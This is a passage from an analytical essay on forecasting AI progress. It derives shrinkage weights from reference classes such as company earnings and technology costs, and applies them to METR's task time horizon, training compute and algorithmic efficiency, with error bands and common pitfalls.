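Nearly all the recent forecasts cover a single period, in which progress sped up and stayed fast. Any method that leans towards an older, slower rate will do badly in such a period. Forecasters outside AI have also predicted slowdowns too early, as with solar power, but in many cases they have expected the fast growth of companies and national economies to last longer than it did. A fair comparison between extending trends and discounting them would need AI forecasts from periods when growth slowed, and the table has none.

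The choice of benchmarks also favours trend extrapolation. Organisers of forecasting contests want questions with interesting outcomes, so they choose tests on which models have begun to improve and still have room to improve. Companies train hardest for the same tests. Tasks on which every model scores zero, such as some of METR's judgement tasks, provide no trend to extrapolate and seldom appear in contests.

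Some forecasters grade their own predictions and may change what they count. The AI Futures Project first estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. Its mid-2026 update raised this to between 70 and 90 per cent, but by then it had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, so part of the improvement may come from the change of sample. During 2025, the group's forecasters also moved their expected dates for the automation of coding later, but in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) one of them moved their median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

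Most importantly, the outcomes share a cause. The same few companies released the models that broke the FrontierMath forecast, the programming forecast and the time-horizon forecasts, and they did so with the same training methods. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth this many independent ones:

**effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

If the six discounted forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, which is a plausible but invented figure, they amount to 1.2 independent tests. If growth had fallen back to its old rate in 2025, most of them would probably have been about right or too high.

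## Setting the weight: a worked forecast

Recent AI forecasts amount to little more than one test, so they aren't enough to set the shrinkage weight. A forecaster also needs evidence from other fields, which supports a weight close to 0 for company earnings, about 0.3 for company sales, and close to 1 for technologies with long records. The choice of weight for AI depends on which of these it resembles.

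### Choosing the reference class

| Series | What drives growth | Do rivals erode it? | How noisy is the measure? | How did cases get into the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company earnings | The gap between sales and costs | Yes, directly | Very | Nearly all listed firms, but only survivors can complete a run |
| Company sales | Demand and new markets | Slowly | Little | As for earnings |
| Technology costs | Learning and scale across an industry | No | More for faster technologies | Mostly published records of falling costs |
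| One AI company's lead | Its own methods and chips | Yes, by copying | Very | People notice the leader |
| Best time horizon of any model | Compute, algorithms and training | No | About a factor of two per model | A steep chart became famous |
| Training compute | Spending and chip supply | Partly, by bidding for the same chips | Moderately, as outsiders estimate it | The largest known runs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Research | No, good methods spread | Extremely | The few pairs of models that researchers can compare |

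These series differ most in how competition affects them. A company's profits grow more slowly when a rival copies its product. If a rival copies an AI company's training method, the first company loses some of its lead, but the best available model is no worse, and two companies can now improve on it.

The runs tests also measured growth relative to other firms, so they are most relevant to whether one laboratory or one benchmark will keep outpacing the rest. Suppose one company's time horizon grew by 3.3 doublings last year and its rivals' by 2.3. Using the sales weight of 0.3, a forecaster would expect that company's horizon to grow by 2.6 doublings next year if its rivals' horizons grow by 2.3 again. The tests provide little evidence about whether the whole field will slow down.

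The finance comparison has some relevance to AI because AI developers are companies too, and somebody has to pay for their chips. Chan and colleagues find it hard to see how business profits could grow much faster than the whole economy over the long term. Size also seems to limit growth. The fastest-growing tenth of large firms increased their sales by at least about 16 per cent a year over ten years, compared with 18 per cent for the fastest-growing tenth of all firms. Spending on AI training faces the same kind of limit, which is a good reason to expect compute growth to slow eventually but doesn't show that capability growth will fall back within two years.

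Technology costs are a closer match for METR's time horizon, because both measure a whole field against its own past. The match is still loose, because none of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested improved as fast as the horizon has grown. In natural logarithms, the fastest of them, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.84 a year. The horizon has grown by 1.29 a year since 2019, and by 2.31 a year at the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026.

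The AI record is also short, and METR keeps re-measuring it, whereas the 1990 price of a solar module doesn't need revising when new modules come out. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that the growth rate since 2023 was within 11 per cent of the rate since 2019. Ten months later, using newer models and a revised set of tasks, METR estimated that the rate since 2023 was 50 per cent higher than the rate since 2019.

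These differences justify giving the AI trend a weight below 1, the value that suits a long technology record, but not the near-zero weight that suits earnings. They also don't show that AI must return to a slower rate. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

### Where the weight comes from

The shrinkage weight can be derived from two quantities. Suppose a series' measured growth is the sum of a lasting part and noise, and its future growth is the same lasting part plus new noise. The weight that gives the smallest average squared error is the covariance of measured and future growth divided by the variance of measured growth. Old and new noise are unrelated, so the covariance is just the variance of the lasting part:

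**w = variance of lasting growth ÷ (variance of lasting growth + variance of noise)**

The weight, w, is therefore the share of the variation in measured growth that lasts. If the lasting differences between series are as large as the noise, w is 0.5.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the variance of lasting growth rates across the 53 technologies is about 0.022, and the average variance of a single year's shock is about 0.026. Averaging m yearly changes divides the shock variance by m, so a trend estimated from a shorter record is noisier and gets less weight.

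| Length of record | Variance of noise | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full records | 0.002 | 0.93 |
| Five yearly changes | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Two yearly changes | 0.013 | 0.63 |
| One yearly change | 0.026 | 0.46 |

These weights assume independent shocks. If shocks carry over from year to year as strongly as Farmer and Lafond estimated, the weight for five changes falls from 0.81 to about 0.71. Five very fast technologies account for most of the lasting variation, so the weights would be lower for a group of ordinary chemicals.

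### A weight for the time horizon

For the time horizon, the natural reference average is METR's long-run rate since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, or 1.86 doublings a year. The recent rate is a doubling every 3.6 months, or 3.33 a year. The weight depends on how much of the difference, 1.47 doublings a year, will last.

One of the two main sources of noise is ordinary yearly shocks, which have a standard deviation of roughly one doubling, as estimated below. If the recent rate is estimated from two years of data, these shocks contribute a variance of 0.5.

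The other source of error is measurement. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, or 0.77 more doublings a year. If the two estimates had independent errors of equal size, each error would have a standard deviation of about 0.54, or a variance of 0.3. This is only one comparison, and the two sets of tasks overlapped, so the true error may be larger.

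Other details support a large allowance for measurement error. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the old suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Running each task several times helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected under independence. After METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6, METR researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," as Understanding AI reported.

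The lasting variation is harder to estimate, because AI has only one history. Processor performance offers a rough guide. It grew at four successive rates, of 25, 52, 23 and 12 per cent a year, whose standard deviation is about half their average. Half of METR's long-run rate is close to one doubling a year, which gives a variance of 1. The weight is then

**1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.56**

Processor performance is in the historical record partly because its growth rate changed so often. Relying on it may therefore overstate the lasting variation and make the weight too high. If the standard deviation were half a doubling, the weight would be 0.24.

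### Picking the steepest chart

People tend to discuss the chart with the steepest line, and part of its steepness is usually luck. Suppose several charts track the same progress with independent errors of equal size. The steepest of two overstates growth by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the steepest of ten by 1.54.

The noise variance of 0.8 used above gives a standard deviation of 0.89 doublings a year. A forecaster can subtract the expected overstatement from the 1.47-doubling difference before applying the weight, which is equivalent to applying a lower weight to the original difference.

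| Number of charts the steepest was chosen from | Expected overstatement, doublings a year | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 0.04 |

Real AI charts share many models and tasks, so their errors are not independent, and picking the steepest chart does less damage than the table suggests. But a forecaster still has plenty of room to select, through the choice of start date, benchmark and success rate. METR also does not measure every model. An August 2026 copy of its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon.

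The 2024 speed-up shows that a forecaster can also err by discounting a new trend. According to *metr time horizons now 10x year*, METR had suggested in its original report that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, based on only six data points. There was good reason to discount such a small sample, but the faster pace continued.

A weight of 0.5 is a reasonable round figure, between the 0.56 for a chart chosen without regard to its slope and the 0.37 for the steeper of two charts. Giving the rate since 2024 a weight of 0.5 would also have predicted the past year's growth, although this check partly reuses the same data.

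### The time horizon in November 2028

The forecast starts from METR's November 2026 result, taken as a 50% horizon of one work week (about 40 hours), so the growth factor equals the forecast horizon in work weeks.

| Assumption | Doublings a year | Doublings in two years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate continues (w = 0) | 1.86 | 3.7 | 13-fold |
| Equal weights (w = 0.5) | 2.60 | 5.2 | 37-fold |
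| Recent rate continues (w = 1) | 3.33 | 6.7 | 100-fold |

The central forecast is therefore about 37 work weeks, or most of a working year, in November 2028.

An error band needs an estimate of K, the size of a typical yearly shock. METR's models come out at irregular intervals, but shocks between two models have a variance of K² multiplied by the years between them. So each pair of successive models gives a rough estimate:

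**K² ≈ (actual growth − average growth × years between models)² ÷ years between models**

This gives an average K of about 1.5 doublings when applied to seven models on the January 2026 suite, from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Much of that comes from the nearly flat period before May 2024 and the rapid rise after it. Errors in measuring individual models also inflate K, especially when two releases are close together, and unlike real shocks, these errors do not accumulate over time.

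Other estimates of K fall on both sides of 1.5. The yearly doubling times that ryan_greenblatt calculated (210, 185 and 135 days) vary by only about 0.5 doublings a year, but averaging over whole periods smooths out some of the shocks. Among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster also had larger shocks, and extending their fitted line to 2.6 doublings a year gives a K of about 2. This forecast uses a K of 1 to allow for measurement error in the 1.5 estimate.

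The technology formula gives an error variance of K²(τ + τ²/m), with τ at 2 years. The central forecast mixes a recent rate with a longer one, so this section uses 3 yearly changes for m, the length of the record. The variance is then 2 + 4/3, or 3.3, and the standard deviation is 1.8 doublings. The 80 per cent band runs from 7-fold to 185-fold growth, and the 95 per cent band from 3-fold to 440-fold.

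This band leaves out the risk of a lasting slowdown, because K is estimated from METR's record, which contains none. Lindy's law gives a seven-year-old trend a 22 per cent chance of a break within two years. Suppose the break comes after one year and is equally likely to halve or double the growth rate. Growth over the two years is then 15-fold if the rate halves and about 220-fold if it doubles. Including both possibilities lowers the bottom of the 95 per cent band slightly, to 2.7-fold, and raises the top more, to about 750-fold.

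The horizon would also be far outside the range anyone has tested. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours. The central forecast is roughly 50 times that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising with the logarithm of human time beyond the tested range. If difficulty rises more slowly for very long tasks, the horizon could jump without a comparable jump in ability, and if it rises faster, the horizon could stall while AIs kept improving.

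### Which choice moves the answer most

The next table changes one choice at a time and leaves the rest of the central forecast alone.

| Choice | Lower growth | Higher growth |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on recent growth | 0: 13-fold | 1: 100-fold |
| Reference average | Average of 53 technologies: 11-fold | METR's rate since 2023: 70-fold |
| Recent growth rate | Since 2023: 25-fold | Since 2024, January 2026 estimate: 63-fold |
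| Break after one year | Growth halves: 15-fold | Growth doubles: 220-fold |
| Shocks and slope error (95% band) | 3-fold | 440-fold |

The central forecast depends most on the weight, and almost as much on the reference average. Two forecasters who agree on a weight of 0.5 can still differ sixfold because they expect growth to revert to different averages. A small change in the weight has much less effect, with a move from 0.5 to 0.4 lowering the forecast from 37-fold to 30-fold.

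Shocks matter more than any of these choices, and K is the least certain number in the calculation. The 95 per cent band extends a factor of 3.5 in each direction from the central forecast if K is 0.5, and a factor of about 40 if K is 1.5. A forecaster who publishes only a central figure therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty, however carefully they chose between weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

The starting point adds a smaller error. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would change the forecast in hours but hardly affect the growth factor. The forecast also applies only to tasks like METR's. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues in which human completion time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

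### The same method for compute and efficiency

Training compute depends on spending, so sales are its closest match in finance. Compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, or 2.32 doublings, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold, or 1.72 doublings. Since the largest runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever, capacity growth is a sensible reference average. Over two years, the recent rate gives 25-fold growth, the reference rate gives 11-fold, and equal weights give about 17-fold. Giving the recent rate the weight of 0.3 suggested by the sales data lowers the forecast to 14-fold.

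The weight makes little difference here because the two rates are close. It is more useful to check whether companies have ordered enough chips, power and data centres to keep capacity growing 3.3-fold a year. A forecaster should also allow for the published compute trend being too steep, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests.

A cost curve can deserve a weight near 1, in part because technology forecasters usually know what a product cost last year. Algorithmic efficiency resembles a cost curve, but AI researchers disagree about how fast it has already grown, so its trend deserves less weight. Anson Ho guesses tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Treated as measurement error, that interval implies a standard deviation of 1.8 doublings a year, or a variance of 3.3. If lasting growth has a standard deviation of one doubling a year, as assumed for the time horizon,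 the weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 3.3), or 0.23.

Epoch AI's older estimate that compute needs halve every eight months can serve as the reference average. It gives 8-fold growth in two years, while Ho's guess gives 100-fold. With a weight of 0.23 on Ho's guess, the forecast is about 14-fold. The weight is low because progress in algorithms is poorly measured, not because it is likely to fade.

Together, the two forecasts imply about 7.9 doublings of effective compute. At the earlier estimate of 0.59 horizon doublings per doubling of effective compute, the time horizon would grow about 25-fold, compared with 37-fold in the direct forecast. The two figures are reasonably close, but the comparison isn't an independent check because the 0.59 estimate comes from METR's horizon data.

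### When to change the weight

One impressive or disappointing model should hardly change the weight. Over six months, the recent rate implies 1.7 doublings and the long-run rate 0.9. The difference of 0.7 is about the size of a typical shock over that period, without counting measurement error. After two years the difference is 2.9 doublings, roughly twice the combined effect of shocks and measurement error, so the data are much more informative.

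A longer record raises the weight slowly. If the recent pace holds for another year, its record grows from two years to three, and the weight rises from 0.56 to 0.61. Better measurement can raise the weight as much. If METR runs the same models on its old and new tasks and finds nearly the same growth rate, a forecaster could reduce the 0.3 allowance for measurement error. Removing the allowance entirely would raise the weight to 0.67.

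Changes in the inputs deserve a faster response because they often come before changes in capability growth. Delayed data centres, a memory shortage or falling investment would each justify lowering the weight on recent growth. If supply grows as planned and companies can still expand their largest training runs, the weight can stay the same or rise.

AI's own contribution to research is the hardest sign to interpret. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of capability progress requires speeding up researchers' work by a factor of about four to nine, since compute also limits progress. She thinks Anthropic now needs perhaps a tenfold speed-up, because improvements keep getting harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. By Cotra's argument, the pace of progress should eventually slow if that figure stops rising and compute grows no faster. But self-reports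 are weak evidence, because people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees a moderate case for expecting AI to speed up its own progress. If extra research labour has already helped double the pace, a shortage of compute for experiments cannot be as severe as some economists believed, but Davidson thinks the shortage could still slow progress later. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, though readers cannot see the redacted evidence. A forecaster could extend the band upward but raise the weight only if the faster pace persists.

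Results on harder kinds of work also matter. If AIs start to succeed at the judgement tasks they failed in METR's November update, and then improve as fast as they do on coding, the recent growth rate will look less like a result of training on easily checked problems.

### Common mistakes

Mean reversion pulls growth towards an average, not necessarily towards zero as some forecasters assume. Fast-growing companies fell back to roughly the growth rate of the economy, and the average technology in Farmer and Lafond's data kept getting cheaper. In the worked forecast, replacing METR's long-run rate with zero as the reference average cuts two-year growth from 37-fold to 10-fold, with the weight still at 0.5.

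Another mistake is to treat a saturated benchmark as a plateau in ability. Suppose a forecaster had entered 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable range in May 2026, for every later model. Recent growth would appear to be zero, and the same formula would predict a horizon of only 58 hours two years later. By November, METR was already reporting success on tasks of about a work week. A saturated benchmark can't measure recent growth, so the forecaster needs a harder test or the growth rate from before saturation.

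Several charts of the same trend add little weight if their errors are strongly correlated. If five series each had a noise variance of 0.8 and independent errors, their average would have a noise variance of 0.16, and the weight would rise from 0.56 to 0.86. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the noise variance of the average would be 0.67 and the weight would rise to 0.60. AI series are probably closer to the correlated case, because the same few companies train the models.
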